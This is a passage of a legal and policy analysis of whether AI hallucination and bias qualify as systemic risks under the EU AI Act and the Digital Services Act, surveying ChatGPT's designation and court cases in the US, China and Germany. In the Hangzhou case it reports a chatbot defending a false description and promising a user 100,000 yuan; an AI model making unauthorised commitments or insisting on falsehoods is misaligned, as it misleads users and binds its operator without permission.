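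They then decide that discrimination passes the test. They admit that research on model size and bias is mixed, so they rely largely on how people use the most advanced models. Organisations use these models for more purposes, users trust them more, and the models' remaining biases are subtle, so the total harm is greater. They think discrimination also meets the condition about the EU market, because biased hiring puts the wrong people in jobs and biased lending denies credit to people who would repay it.

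Hallucination has at best what they call "a narrow road" to being classified as a systemic risk. They argue that hallucination rates fall as models improve, which suggests that the risk is lower in the most capable models. It could still qualify if advanced models state falsehoods more convincingly, with better prose and plausible references, so that people act on them more often.

Hacker and colleagues treat the two failures unequally. Wider use and greater trust apply to hallucination as much as to discrimination, so if these factors make discrimination specific to advanced models, they should make hallucination specific to them too. But if these factors count, the specificity condition adds little to the definition, because almost any fault in a popular model would meet it and the definition already deals with reach separately.

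A hypothetical example separates the effect of capability from that of reach.

| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Answers per day | 1 million | 100 million |
| Answers that are false | 10% | 3% |
| False answers that somebody acts on | 1% | 2% |
| Harmful answers per million | 1,000 | 600 |
| Harmful answers per day | 1,000 | 60,000 |

The newer model does sixty times as much harm per day, although each answer is safer. The older model would have produced 100,000 harmful answers if it had given all 100 million. The increase in harm therefore comes entirely from the newer model's greater reach, and its improved capability made that increase smaller.

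Because the share of false answers fell from 10% to 3%, users would have to be more than 3.3 times as likely to act on a false answer for the risk per answer to rise, assuming the harm was equally severe. In the example, they are only twice as likely. But the severity could also change. If people asked the older model about films and the newer one about medicine, and each harmful answer did twice as much damage, the newer model's risk per answer would be 20% higher.

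The medical example is the best argument for counting some forms of wider use. People give better models more serious work, so part of a model's reach results from its capabilities. For example, a hiring firm would not have let a chatbot from 2020 rank applicants. It would be difficult to separate harm caused by new abilities from harm caused by marketing or a low price, but the definition seems to require something like that.

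### Does either failure grow with capability?

Most of the evidence suggests that more capable models have a lower risk of hallucination per answer, though not consistently. Hacker and colleagues cite a 2024 study of references for systematic reviews in which the hallucination rate was 40% for GPT-3.5 and 29% for GPT-4. They also cite rates of 17% and 33% for two specialised legal research tools. Those rates show that hallucination persisted in professional products, but not whether stronger models hallucinate less than weaker ones.

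Among the leading models of late 2026, greater accuracy doesn't always mean fewer wrong answers. On AA-Omniscience, Claude Fable 5.2 was more accurate than Claude Opus 5.5 and gave fewer wrong answers. But Gemini 4 Argon gave fewer correct answers than either and also the fewest wrong ones, because it abstained so often. Hallucination can therefore depend more on how a developer trains a model to handle uncertainty than on how much the model knows. Since a developer can reduce hallucination without making the model less advanced, it is hard to describe it as specific to high-impact capabilities.

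The harm from invented references in scientific papers also grew with use, as in the hypothetical example. The number of these references rose sharply from mid-2024 through 2025, while models were improving. More researchers were using chatbots to write, and that probably outweighed any fall in the error rate.

The case for treating hallucination as a systemic risk under the Act depends on whether people believe the false answers of better models more readily, and none of this tests that. An experiment could give people false answers to the same questions from an old model and a new one, and record how often they check or act on them. If reliance rose faster than the error rate fell, the case would be much stronger.

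The evidence on whether bias increases with model size is more mixed. Hacker and colleagues cite research in which implicit bias seemed to increase with size in the Llama and GPT families. They also cite work by Anthropic in which larger models, trained with feedback, showed less of certain explicit biases. In a large comparison they cite, size did not guarantee fairness. CDT cites a 2024 study in which larger models understood African-American English better but could also be more prejudiced against it.

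The dialect study is the best example of a bias linked to capability, because the model's bias grew with its skill. An employer who tested such a model for comprehension would see an improvement and might give it more interviews to assess. But the study, like most of this research, compares larger models with smaller ones, while the law compares the most advanced models with the rest. These comparisons can differ because a small model from 2026 can outperform a large one from 2023.

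Audits across generations of models show bias changing direction more than growing steadily. In Gao and colleagues' tests, most later models leaned the opposite way on race from the 2023 model, by a roughly similar amount, so a provider could fairly argue that its newest model was no more biased than its oldest. Age bias may be an exception, but the evidence for it compares models before and after post-training, not weak models with strong ones.

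Agreement between models is a better candidate for a risk that grows with capability. Kim, Garg and colleagues found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes. If that also holds for hiring, better models could make it more likely that the same qualified person is rejected everywhere, even if no model becomes more biased on average. A provider would need to test this with job applications, but the argument links the risk to advanced models without relying on how many users they have.

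On present evidence, the case that discrimination is specific to frontier models is somewhat stronger than the case for hallucination, but the difference is smaller than Hacker and colleagues suggest. The risk of hallucination in each answer seems mostly to fall as models improve, while the risk of bias in each decision shows no clear trend. Neither risk clearly shows the significant increase that the law seems to require.

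### Company frameworks and the first enforcement

The drafters consulted companies' own safety frameworks but found them little help. The joint letter examined the early 2025 frameworks of nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, and found only one that seriously addressed human rights and child sexual abuse material. The Code did not yet exist when these versions were current. A company that omits bias from its framework may still test for it, but a bad result would not trigger the framework's safeguards or delay a release.

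Signatories must now give the AI Office an unredacted copy of their framework and report how they have assessed and reduced systemic risks. The public may see much less. CDT complained that the third draft made disclosure the exception, requiring companies to publish only what was necessary to assess and mitigate systemic risks. Hugging Face, which hosts openly available models, criticised the same draft in its commentary *EU AI Act* for discouraging providers from sharing evaluations. Shared results would be very important because deciding whether a risk is specific to frontier models means comparing one company's model with other companies' models.

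The AI Office sent providers of general-purpose models its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers took effect, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents such providers. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their duties under Article 55. It is unclear whether any questions concerned bias or hallucination, but Article 55 covers the sources of systemic risk as well as the risks themselves, so the Office has grounds to ask about both.

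The Office has also opened a complaint tool, a channel for whistleblowers and another for companies that build products on general-purpose models. A vendor of CV software that found the same bias after every update could now report it to the regulator as well as to the model's developer. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance. The leading models of late 2026 are too recent to qualify for that deadline, so the AI Office could already ask their providers for the comparison with older models they used to decide whether to keep discrimination on their lists.

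## Classification by a service's reach or by its use

Under the Code of Practice, a provider can argue that a bias is not a systemic risk because its previous model was just as biased. The Digital Services Act (DSA) makes no such comparison with earlier models. Its strictest duties depend on how many people in the EU use a service, whatever model it runs on. The AI Act's high-risk rules depend on what a system is for. A false answer about an election and a biased ranking of job applicants therefore fall under different laws, and some serious failures fall under neither law.

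### Duties that begin at 45 million users

The Commission designates an online platform or search engine as "very large" once it has at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. The company must then assess the systemic risks that arise from the design, functioning or use of its service, take reasonable measures to reduce them and pay for an independent audit every year. The assessment is due annually and before the company launches any feature likely to have a critical impact on these risks, according to *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues*, a commentary by the law firm Slaughter and May. The Commission can fine a company that breaks the rules up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

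The DSA sets no maximum number of errors, but a company can break the law just by assessing a risk badly. In May 2026 the Commission fined the online marketplace Temu €200 million for failing to assess the risks of illegal products, PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026) reports. The fine came two years after Temu's designation.

### False election information and discriminatory advice

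If a chatbot tells voters that they can register until 20 May when the deadline is 10 May, the statement probably isn't illegal content under the DSA. But Article 34 separately covers negative effects on elections, even when the content is legal and nobody meant to deceive. The Commission applied this to AI in March 2024, when it questioned Bing, Google Search and six other services about the risks of generative AI and gave hallucinations as an example.

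A single wrong election date is not a systemic risk, but errors add up across many users. If 1% of a chatbot's 159 million users asked about voting in a given month, and 2% of them got a wrong answer, about 32,000 people would be misinformed. These errors would hardly matter if spread across 27 countries, but they could exceed the winning margin if concentrated in one close regional election. A good assessment would therefore have to examine individual elections as well as the EU total.

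Discriminatory output falls under Article 34's category of fundamental rights. If a chatbot's advice on what salary to request showed the 1% to 2.8% gap that Keita and colleagues found, a woman who followed that advice for a €50,000 job would ask for €500 to €1,400 less than a man. No employer would have treated her differently, so she would have trouble bringing a discrimination claim. A very large service would still have to consider the effect, because Article 34 covers foreseeable negative effects on rights as well as proven violations.

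### The designation of ChatGPT

On 31 August 2026 ChatGPT became the first AI chatbot the Commission had designated under the DSA. OpenAI had declared an average of 159.1 million monthly EU users of its search function for the six months to 31 March, according to Creatives Unite's *Commission*. That was more than three times the threshold. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* gives a figure of 185.6 million for the six months to 30 September. Companies supply these numbers, and the Commission publishes them without endorsing how they were counted.

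The European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that qualifies as an online search engine because it can search the web in response to users' questions. The DSA defines a search engine as a service that lets people search, in principle, all websites and returns results in any format, so a written answer can count as a search result.

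The other option was to call ChatGPT a very large online platform, the category for social networks and marketplaces. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, notes that platforms have some protection from liability for what their users post. Putting a chatbot in that category would have implied that its answers were somebody else's content, and OpenAI could have tried to use the label as a defence against claims over false statements. A Commission source cited in Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a Very Large Online Platform* said the conclusion would have been different if ChatGPT had been part of a social network, as Grok is. Two chatbots that make the same false statement can therefore come under the DSA in different ways because of the products around them.

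The Commission's text says the extra duties begin four months from notification, "i.e. by January 2027". Four months from 31 August end on 31 December, which matches PPC Land's date of the end of December. *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA* (Stanciuc, 2026) mistakenly gives the end of November 2026, although it also says that the companies have four months. In early December 2026 OpenAI is still preparing for these duties, though the DSA's general rules for search engines already apply to ChatGPT.

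### Does ordinary chat count?

It is less clear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. The Commission named ChatGPT as a whole, but the figure of 159.1 million counts only people who use search. OpenAI said that "ChatGPT search operates as a search service under the DSA", according to PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Faces Greater Regulatory Oversight by EU*. Stan, citing Politico, explains that a request to name the candidates in a local election should be covered, but a conversation about whom to vote for may not be. MLex, a regulatory news service, reports that a cross-party group of EU lawmakers asked the Commission whether search and conversation are one service and whether treating them separately would leave gaps.

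Article 34 may cover the chat function, because it requires a company to assess its service's "related systems" too. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) see a case for treating chat as a related system in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*. In its press release, the Commission also says that designation lets it investigate related systems "where applicable", but it does not say whether chat is one.

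Vermeulen and Lemoine compare ChatGPT with Snapchat, which the Commission designated for its social network but not for its messaging service. This precedent seems to favour leaving chat out, but the two products work differently. Snapchat users message each other privately, separately from what they post in public, while ChatGPT gives all its answers in one continuous conversation, whether or not it has searched. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules. Implementation Is the Hard Part*, notes that users no longer have to select a search mode, because ChatGPT decides when to search. If Holmen asked about himself today, whether the answer was covered might depend on whether ChatGPT looked up his name.

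Excluding answers given without a search from the rules would be a poor way to reduce hallucination. Those answers depend on what the model learned in training, which may include little about local candidates. A company could also reduce its legal exposure by making its chatbot search less often. The Commission would do better to treat the model as a related system in every conversation on the designated service. Its response to OpenAI's first risk assessment should show whether it agrees.

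The timing of assessments is another difficulty. Slaughter and May point out that model updates change generative AI quickly and that companies have little guidance on how to assess it. Artificial Analysis published results for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra within about a month of each other, and the hallucination rate for GPT-6.2 Astra was nine points higher. An annual assessment could miss such a change unless the Commission treats a new model as a feature with a critical impact.

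Designation gives vetted researchers a right to request data for studies of systemic risk, which may reveal problems the annual assessment misses. Researchers could ask OpenAI how often ChatGPT searches before it answers questions about elections, then compare the error rates of answers with and without a search. The comparison would provide evidence on whether limiting designation to search leaves out the more dangerous answers. It would also be a useful check on the audits, since companies choose their own auditors, as Olaizola Rosenblat notes.

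### Recital 118 and models inside large services

The designation may also affect OpenAI's duties under the AI Act. Under Recital 118 of that Act, when a company embeds an AI system or model in a very large platform or search engine, regulators should presume that it has met the corresponding duties in the AI Act, because the DSA already requires it to manage the resulting risks. The presumption ends if significant systemic risks that the DSA does not cover emerge and are identified in the model.

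This saves a company from assessing the same risk twice, but it could leave a gap when a model has uses outside the designated service. OpenAI also sells other firms access to its models, and one of them might build a tool that ranks job applicants by their CVs. A DSA assessment would cover ChatGPT's answers to its own users, so even a thorough one might never test how the model ranks applicants for another company. If the presumption covered everything the model does, the AI Office might assume that OpenAI had dealt with a bias that nobody had tested for. The same could happen with false answers in ordinary chat if the DSA assessment covered only search.

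The recital limits this gap because it refers only to corresponding duties. The law firm Burges Salmon writes in *When a Chatbot Becomes a Search Engine* that some DSA obligations "do not map neatly onto the AI Act framework". For example, the DSA has no equivalent of the duty in Article 55 of the AI Act to protect the model against cyberattacks. Article 55 also has no exemption for large platforms, and a recital cannot create one. The most sensible reading is that the presumption covers only what a model does inside the designated service, and only the risks that the company has assessed there.

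### What high-risk systems must do about bias and accuracy

The AI Act's high-risk rules apply no matter how few people a system affects. Article 9 requires the provider to manage risks for as long as the system is in use. The provider must identify known and foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimate them for both normal use and foreseeable misuse, and reduce them until the remaining risk is acceptable. It must also test the system against metrics and thresholds it set in advance. Setting them in advance should prevent what Meding calls fairness hacking, although the provider would still choose the metric.

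Article 10 requires the data that providers use to train and test a system to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. Providers must also look for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination and take steps to prevent or reduce them. But a vendor needs to know which applicants belong to an ethnic group to find out whether a tool disfavours that group, and the GDPR restricts the use of such data. The 2026 amendments extended the legal basis for certain kinds of bias detection, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

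Checking the data will miss some biases. A vendor that builds on another company's model may never see the text it was trained on, and bias can come from post-training or from the wording of the vendor's instructions to the model. The vendor has to test the finished tool to find these biases, so Article 9 may matter more than Article 10 for products built on general-purpose models.

Of the high-risk rules, Article 15 comes closest to regulating hallucination. It requires an appropriate level of accuracy throughout the system's life, but the Act gives no number. The provider must state in the instructions for use what the level is and how it was measured. Suppose a tool summarises each CV in 50 factual claims, and 1% of all claims are false. The provider could truthfully state 99% accuracy. But if the errors are independent, about 39.5% of applicants (1 − 0.99⁵⁰) would have at least one false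 claim in their summary. An employer choosing a tool needs this error rate per applicant at least as much as the accuracy per claim.

A good overall figure can also hide poor accuracy for one group. Article 13 partly addresses this by requiring the instructions to describe, where appropriate, how the system performs for particular groups of people.

The 2026 amendments postponed duties for AI systems used in hiring and credit scoring until 2 December 2027. FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, lists risk management, human oversight and accuracy among them. The duty to report serious incidents involving these systems starts the same day, according to Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank.

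### Why a hiring tool is inside and a chatbot usually outside

The Commission published draft guidelines on high-risk classification on 19 May 2026 and planned to adopt the final version by the end of the year, according to EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft High-Risk Guidelines*. The guidelines help companies and regulators interpret the Act, but only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what it means.

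Classification depends on the system's intended purpose, the use its provider designed and described it for. Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, includes filtering job applications and evaluating candidates. Skadden's *AI Act Update* (2026) describes an exception for listed uses that pose no significant risk, for example because the system does not materially influence a decision. A program that only converts CVs into a common format might qualify. The tool in the hiring case would not, because its ranking is a primary input to the recruiter's decision. The exception also never applies to systems that profile people, and scoring a person's suitability for a job is profiling.

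A general chatbot usually falls outside the high-risk category because its provider offers it for almost any task rather than for a listed high-risk use. According to William Fry's *EU publishes draft guidelines on classification of high-risk AI systems*, however, a disclaimer in the terms of service does not keep a system out of the category if the provider's examples and advertising promote high-risk uses. For example, a company that advertised its assistant as a quick way to shortlist job applicants could not avoid the rules by forbidding recruitment in its terms.

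The employer can also change the classification. Under Article 25, anyone who gives a general-purpose system a new, high-risk purpose becomes its legal provider. A small firm that regularly pastes CVs into a chatbot and asks for the best five could therefore become responsible for the system's data, testing and accuracy. It would have no access to the training data and might not know the rule existed. Applicants would be unlikely to find out either. The rule fills a gap on paper, but regulators will struggle to enforce it against employers who use chatbots informally.

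### What each approach misses

| Failure | DSA duties for very large services | AI Act high-risk duties |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT searches the web and gives a wrong voting deadline | Yes, from January 2027 | No |
| ChatGPT gives the same wrong deadline without searching | Unclear | No |
| A CV tool ranks women low | No | Yes, from 2 December 2027 |
| A judge's research tool invents a precedent | No | Yes, from 2 December 2027 |
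| A lawyer's research tool invents a precedent | No | No |
| A chatbot with 10 million EU users gives a wrong drug dose | No | Usually no |

The DSA's duties for very large services apply to platforms and search engines, based on how many users they have rather than how many people they affect. A tool that scores CVs is neither a platform nor a search engine, and the applicants it scores are not its users. It could assess every job applicant in the EU without coming under those duties.

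The threshold also works poorly for national elections. Denmark has about six million people, so a Danish-language chatbot could reach every voter and still be far below 45 million users. Services can also lose their designation. The Commission ended that of the adult video platform Stripchat in May 2025, and its additional duties stopped four months later. Unlike under the AI Act's capability test, a company does not escape the DSA's additional duties because a rival has built a better model.

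Annex III's list of high-risk uses omits general advice. It covers AI that helps judges research the law, but not the same tool used by lawyers or people representing themselves, who are responsible for most of the invented citations in Charlotin's database. It also covers systems intended to influence how people vote, which excludes a chatbot that accidentally gives voters a wrong deadline.

A widely used chatbot and a hiring tool can harm similar numbers of people. A chatbot that gave one in 10,000 of its 150 million users a false answer that caused serious harm would harm 15,000 people, and a CV tool that wrongly rejected 1% of a million applicants would harm 10,000. A law based only on reach would miss the rejected applicants, and one based only on use would miss the misled chatbot users.

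Classification by use works better for biased decisions, because a provider that knows its tool will select job applicants can test for the mistakes that matter in hiring. For hallucinations in general information, classification by reach works better, because the harm comes mainly from the number of answers and users can ask about any subject. Extending Annex III would therefore have a limited effect. Even if legislators added medical advice to the list, a general chatbot would still answer questions about drug doses without its provider having intended it for medicine. A lower DSA threshold would cover more of these services, but it would also subject smaller companies to yearly audits.

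## Claims for individual harm as an alternative

In January 2026, AI summaries in Google's search results described a Munich publisher as known for scams. The publisher sued and won an injunction under ordinary German civil law. The AI Act didn't help the publisher because, as the court noted, it only allows an injured party to complain to a supervisory authority. Cases like this support the view that lawmakers don't need a category of systemic risk for hallucination or bias, since courts and existing regulators can deal with each wrong as it occurs.

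One advantage of individual claims is that defamation, data protection, discrimination and consumer law apply regardless of a model's capability or a service's reach. Another is that a court needs evidence about only one statement or decision, not a theory of how errors spread through society. But individual claims are enough only if injured people can win their cases and the harms they can sue over make up most of the total harm.

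### The Norwegian complaint

ChatGPT falsely claimed that Arve Hjalmar Holmen had committed murder and received a 21-year sentence, according to noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025). The group's complaint relies on the GDPR's accuracy rule, Article 5(1)(d), which requires companies to take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate personal data. Holmen does not have to prove that anyone believed the story or that it harmed him. Noyb asked the Norwegian authority to make OpenAI delete the output and adjust its model.

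OpenAI warns users that ChatGPT can make mistakes. Noyb's lawyers reply that a company can't escape a legal duty by announcing that it doesn't comply. That seems right for the accuracy rule, because it protects the person ChatGPT describes, who will often never see the warning.

Complainants may find it harder to get the model corrected than to win the legal argument. After an earlier noyb complaint about a public figure's date of birth, OpenAI said it could not correct the date and could only block it for certain prompts. ChatGPT now searches the web when somebody asks who a person is, and noyb accepts that it no longer calls Holmen a murderer. OpenAI told Euronews (2025) that the Holmen complaint concerned a version without this search function.

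Noyb objects that false data may remain inside the model, but the model may never have stored a story about Holmen. It can generate one from word probabilities, in which case there is no record to erase. An order to change how ChatGPT answers questions about private individuals would probably protect them better than an order to delete data.

### Walters v. OpenAI

*Navigating the ghosts in the machine* (Cai, October 2026) compares four court rulings on hallucination. The American ruling concerned Mark Walters, a radio host and gun rights campaigner. In 2023 the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit that had nothing to do with Walters. The summary described the suit as accusing Walters of embezzlement, and he sued OpenAI for defamation.

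Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats Defamation Lawsuit Over ChatGPT Hallucination* (2025) reports that a Georgia judge, Tracie Cason, ruled for OpenAI without a trial on 19 May 2025, in what appears to be the first lawsuit of its kind. A statement is defamatory only if a reasonable reader would take it as fact, and Cason found that a reader in Riehl's position could not have taken ChatGPT's summary that way. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025) explains that ChatGPT carried warnings about inaccurate output and that Riehl admitted he had not believed the summary.

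Walters also failed to prove fault. As a public figure, he had to show "actual malice", meaning that OpenAI knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the risk that it was. Gibson Dunn, the law firm that defended OpenAI, says the judge found no negligence either, because the company worked hard to reduce hallucinations and warned users about those that remained. The judge also held that Walters could not recover any damages.

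Part of this ruling is narrow because it depends on Riehl's disbelief, and a neighbour who read the reply about Holmen might well have believed it. The finding on negligence could matter more. If a warning and a serious effort to reduce errors amount to reasonable care, private individuals will also lose most such cases, because every large provider can show both. However, a county trial court's decision does not bind other courts.

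### Two Chinese rulings

In December 2025, the Hangzhou Internet Court decided what lawyers describe as China's first case on liability for AI hallucination. A student named Liang had asked a chatbot about a university and received an incorrect description of a campus. When he objected, the chatbot's replies defended the description and promised him 100,000 yuan (about $15,000) if it was wrong. A later reply acknowledged the mistake and suggested that he sue in Hangzhou. Liang sued there for 9,999 yuan.

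The court dismissed the claim. CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* (2026) explains that the promise did not bind the company, because an AI system has no legal personality and the company had not used it to make such an offer. The court also found the company not at fault, because it had displayed prominent warnings and used common methods of improving accuracy, such as retrieving documents before answering. Liang offered no evidence of a loss, and the court found that the error had not materially affected his application decisions. Neither side appealed.

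Li Xiaoliang, a lawyer in Nanjing, had more success against Baidu, the Chinese search company. In September 2024 he searched for his own name and got an AI answer saying he had been sentenced to three years in prison for causing an explosion. The conviction was false, but the answer included a real photograph of him in his lawyer's robe. According to Legal Daily's *【法治舆情】舆论关注"人工智能大模型名誉侵权第一案"* (2026), Baidu argued that hallucinations were unforeseeable and that the law should protect it as a neutral provider of technology.

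The court disagreed, reasoning that Baidu had combined text and a photograph into new content and published it, which called for more care than gathering other people's pages. Li had asked for more than 450,000 yuan (about $66,000), but he did not prove his losses and received only a written apology. Sina's *【普法宣传】"AI幻觉"编造罪名，平台被判担责* (2026) reports that a Nanjing appeal court upheld the judgment in 2026.

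Both courts applied a fault standard, so the different results come mainly from the facts. Liang claimed a purely financial loss, for which he had to show that the company had broken a duty of care. Li's claim concerned his reputation, which Chinese law protects more strongly, and he had complained to Baidu before suing. Xu Minchuan, a law professor quoted by Legal Daily, argued that Baidu could have guarded against false criminal records in particular. Xu described hallucination as an inherent risk of language models and called it *xitongxing*, which can mean either "systemic" or "systematic". Xu's argument depends only on the second meaning, because a company can foresee an error that keeps recurring.

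### The Munich injunction

When users entered the Munich publisher's name, Google suggested adding the German word for "scam". The AI summary for that search then said the publisher was a scam and described supposed tricks, citing a law firm's article that didn't mention the publisher. LG München I (2026), a regional court, treated the summary as Google's own statement because it made connections that appeared on none of the linked pages. German law lets a court order whoever causes such harm to stop, regardless of fault, so the publisher did not have to prove that Google had been careless.

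Google argued that users could check the links. The court answered that users' ability to disprove a statement does not excuse it, and that a summary would be of little use if nobody could rely on it without checking. It also denied Google the legal protection that search engines have for other people's content. The linked websites had never made the statements, so if Google had to act only on the obviously unlawful ones, the publisher would have had nobody to sue over the rest.

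Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, considers this theory of liability the unusual part of an otherwise ordinary case. The theory may not last, since the injunction is only interim. A Berlin court decided another case on AI search within days (Grünecker, *AI Search Engines Before German Courts*, 2026), and the law firm SKW Schwarz finds that the Munich decision and a second German one take different approaches.

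| Case | Provider's main defence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Walters, Georgia, 2025 | Warnings and efforts to reduce errors: accepted | Claim dismissed |
| Liang, Hangzhou, 2025 | Warnings and standard safeguards: accepted | Claim dismissed |
| Li, Nanjing, 2026 | Unforeseeable errors, neutral technology: rejected | Written apology |
| Publisher, Munich, 2026 | Users can check the links: rejected | Interim injunction |

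Cai concludes that courts are increasingly holding providers responsible for managing hallucination. The two rulings from 2026 support this, but none of the four claimants received any money. The successful claims also concerned AI answers on search pages, where anyone who entered the same name might see the falsehood. Holmen received his reply in a private chat, so a defamation claim would be harder for him than a data protection complaint.

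### Fault, strict liability and China's general duties

Under fault liability, a provider pays for harm its product causes only if it failed to take reasonable care, but under strict liability it pays even if it was careful. The Hangzhou court preferred fault liability for four reasons, according to 浙江法治报's *全国首例生成式AI"幻觉"引发侵权之诉* (2026): a chatbot has no single purpose against which to test its quality, its answers are not usually highly dangerous, its provider cannot fully foresee or control them, and strict liability might hold back the industry.

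The choice between fault and strict liability matters most for services with many users. Suppose a provider has taken every precaution worth its cost, and its chatbot still causes €10 million of harm a year. Under fault liability the provider owes nothing, and it would still owe nothing if the number of users doubled and the harm rose to €20 million. Under strict liability it would pay for the extra harm, so it would have a reason to consider how many people use the chatbot as well as how often it makes errors. But a provider doesn't collect all the benefits its users enjoy, so if it had to pay for all the harm, it might withdraw a service that did more good than harm.

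China's Supreme People's Court made fault-based liability the default in AI cases nationwide on 7 September 2026. Sarah Zhao explains in *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes* that the court's guidance creates no new law but carries significant authority with judges. Judges should consider how well a company could foresee and control a risk, and what it did to prevent harm. A provider that receives proper notice of content infringing someone's personal rights, such as their reputation, may be liable if it doesn't act promptly. Xinhua's *China's top court sets rules for AI deepfakes and other disputes* (2026) reports that victims can also seek a fast injunction against harm that would be hard to repair.

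The EU is moving towards strict liability for some harms. Its revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product and applies to products that companies put on the market after 8 December 2026. It covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data. Under its recitals, discrimination and breaches of privacy do not trigger liability by themselves, so the directive would not help Holmen or a rejected job applicant. A patient who took a wrong dose on a chatbot's advice might have a claim, although the directive does not treat information itself as a product.

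China also has general duties that cover both failures without any category of systemic risk. Its Interim Measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require providers to take effective steps to prevent discrimination, for example by ethnicity, sex or age, and to improve the accuracy and reliability of their services' output. The measures apply to services of any size or capability, but only those offered to the public, so an employer's internal CV tool would probably fall outside them.

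Xu (2026), in *Regulating hallucination risks in large language models across their lifecycle*, argues that general AI rules are not enough and that neither China nor the EU has a targeted response to hallucination. The Hangzhou ruling partly fills this gap by turning a vague duty of accuracy into requirements for warnings and standard safeguards. The court could set these requirements only because Liang brought a claim, which concerned a campus.

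### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley, who brought the leading American case on bias, suspected that software was rejecting his job applications. He is Black and over 40, and has anxiety and depression. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs through employers' sites that ran on software from Workday, and that every employer rejected him. One rejection arrived at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he had applied. In 2023 he sued Workday itself in a federal court in California.

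In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin ruled that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent, because Mobley had plausibly alleged that the employers had handed part of the selection to its software. She dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination but let him pursue a disparate impact claim. When several employers use the same model, a claimant who can sue the vendor does not need a separate case against each employer.

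In May 2025 Lin let the age claim proceed as a collective action for people aged 40 or over whom Workday's system had declined to recommend since September 2020. Workday objected that the applicants had different qualifications and had applied to different employers. Lin held that they shared the central question of whether the recommendation system disadvantages older applicants. The group could be very large, because Workday had told the court that employers using its software rejected 1.1 billion applications in that period. Workday denies discriminating and says its customers make the hiring decisions. Lin's order was preliminary and did not decide whether the software is biased.

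Mobley's rejections alone could not prove his case. If an applicant has a 5% chance of success with each employer and the decisions are independent, the chance of 100 rejections in 100 applications is about 0.6%. If bias halves the applicant's chance of success to 2.5%, the chance of 100 rejections rises to about 8%. But a weaker applicant who faces no bias might also have a 2.5% chance with each employer, and would be just as likely to get 100 rejections. Only a comparison with many other applicants could show whether bias or a weaker application was the better explanation, and Workday and its customers hold the data needed for it.

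European applicants face the same obstacle. In 2012 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that Galina Meister, whom a German software company had rejected twice for the same post, had no right to learn whether the company had hired somebody else. However, a national court could count the company's refusal to disclose anything as one sign of discrimination. If an applicant can establish facts that suggest discrimination, the employer has to prove that it did not discriminate.

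### Attorneys general and consumer law

American consumer law lets a state sue without first identifying anyone who was harmed. In September 2024 the Texas attorney general settled with Pieces Technologies, whose software summarised patients' records for hospital staff. The company had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000. The attorney general alleged that this figure was probably inaccurate and might have misled hospitals about the product's safety. Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no fine, but it agreed to explain how it defined and calculated such figures.

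The remedy was sensible, because a hallucination rate means little without its denominator. No patient had to prove that a bad summary had led to the wrong treatment. But the case depended on the company's advertising, and a rival that had the same error rate but published no figure would have been harder to pursue.

Much larger cases have followed. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026 (Tech Policy Press, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, October 2026). They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. The complaints cover dangerous medical advice, which may involve hallucination, as well as different failures, such as encouraging delusions and failing to discourage suicide. OpenAI points to its protections for young users. The suits show that states are willing to use consumer law against a chatbot's behaviour,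 but it is too early to know whether they can win.

### What lawsuits reach and what they miss

Lawsuits are good at producing evidence. Mobley's lawyers can ask for records that no outside researcher could obtain, and the Munich publisher's case showed that a summary's main source did not support it. Courts can also compensate claimants who prove their losses, which a risk assessment can't do.

The effect on companies depends on how many victims claim. Suppose a safeguard would cost a provider €1 million and prevent €5 million of harm. If successful claims recover 5% of the harm, the provider expects to pay €250,000 and saves money by leaving the safeguard out. Adding the safeguard saves the provider money only if claims would otherwise recover more than 20% of the harm.

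Many harms from hallucination and bias would fall below that level. A woman who asks for €500 less in salary because of a chatbot's advice would spend more on a lawyer than she lost. A voter who misses a registration deadline loses the chance to vote but has no obvious financial damage to claim. Many victims will not know they were harmed, including patients whose doctors relied on a review that cited invented studies.

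Some groups have no suitable claimant, such as people whom every employer's software rejects but who share no protected characteristic. Courts and scientific journals can also become less reliable without any one reader suffering a loss that a judge would recognise. Individual claims are least able to address these harms, which are the ones the concept of systemic risk describes best.

Collective actions and public enforcement fill part of this gap. Mobley's case could combine claims that would be too small or too difficult to bring separately. But each person has to opt in, so the court must find ways to notify people who may not know that Workday's software assessed them. In the EU, a 2020 directive lets approved organisations sue on behalf of consumers under laws that include the GDPR, the DSA and the AI Act. Because it protects consumers, it would be of little use to job applicants.

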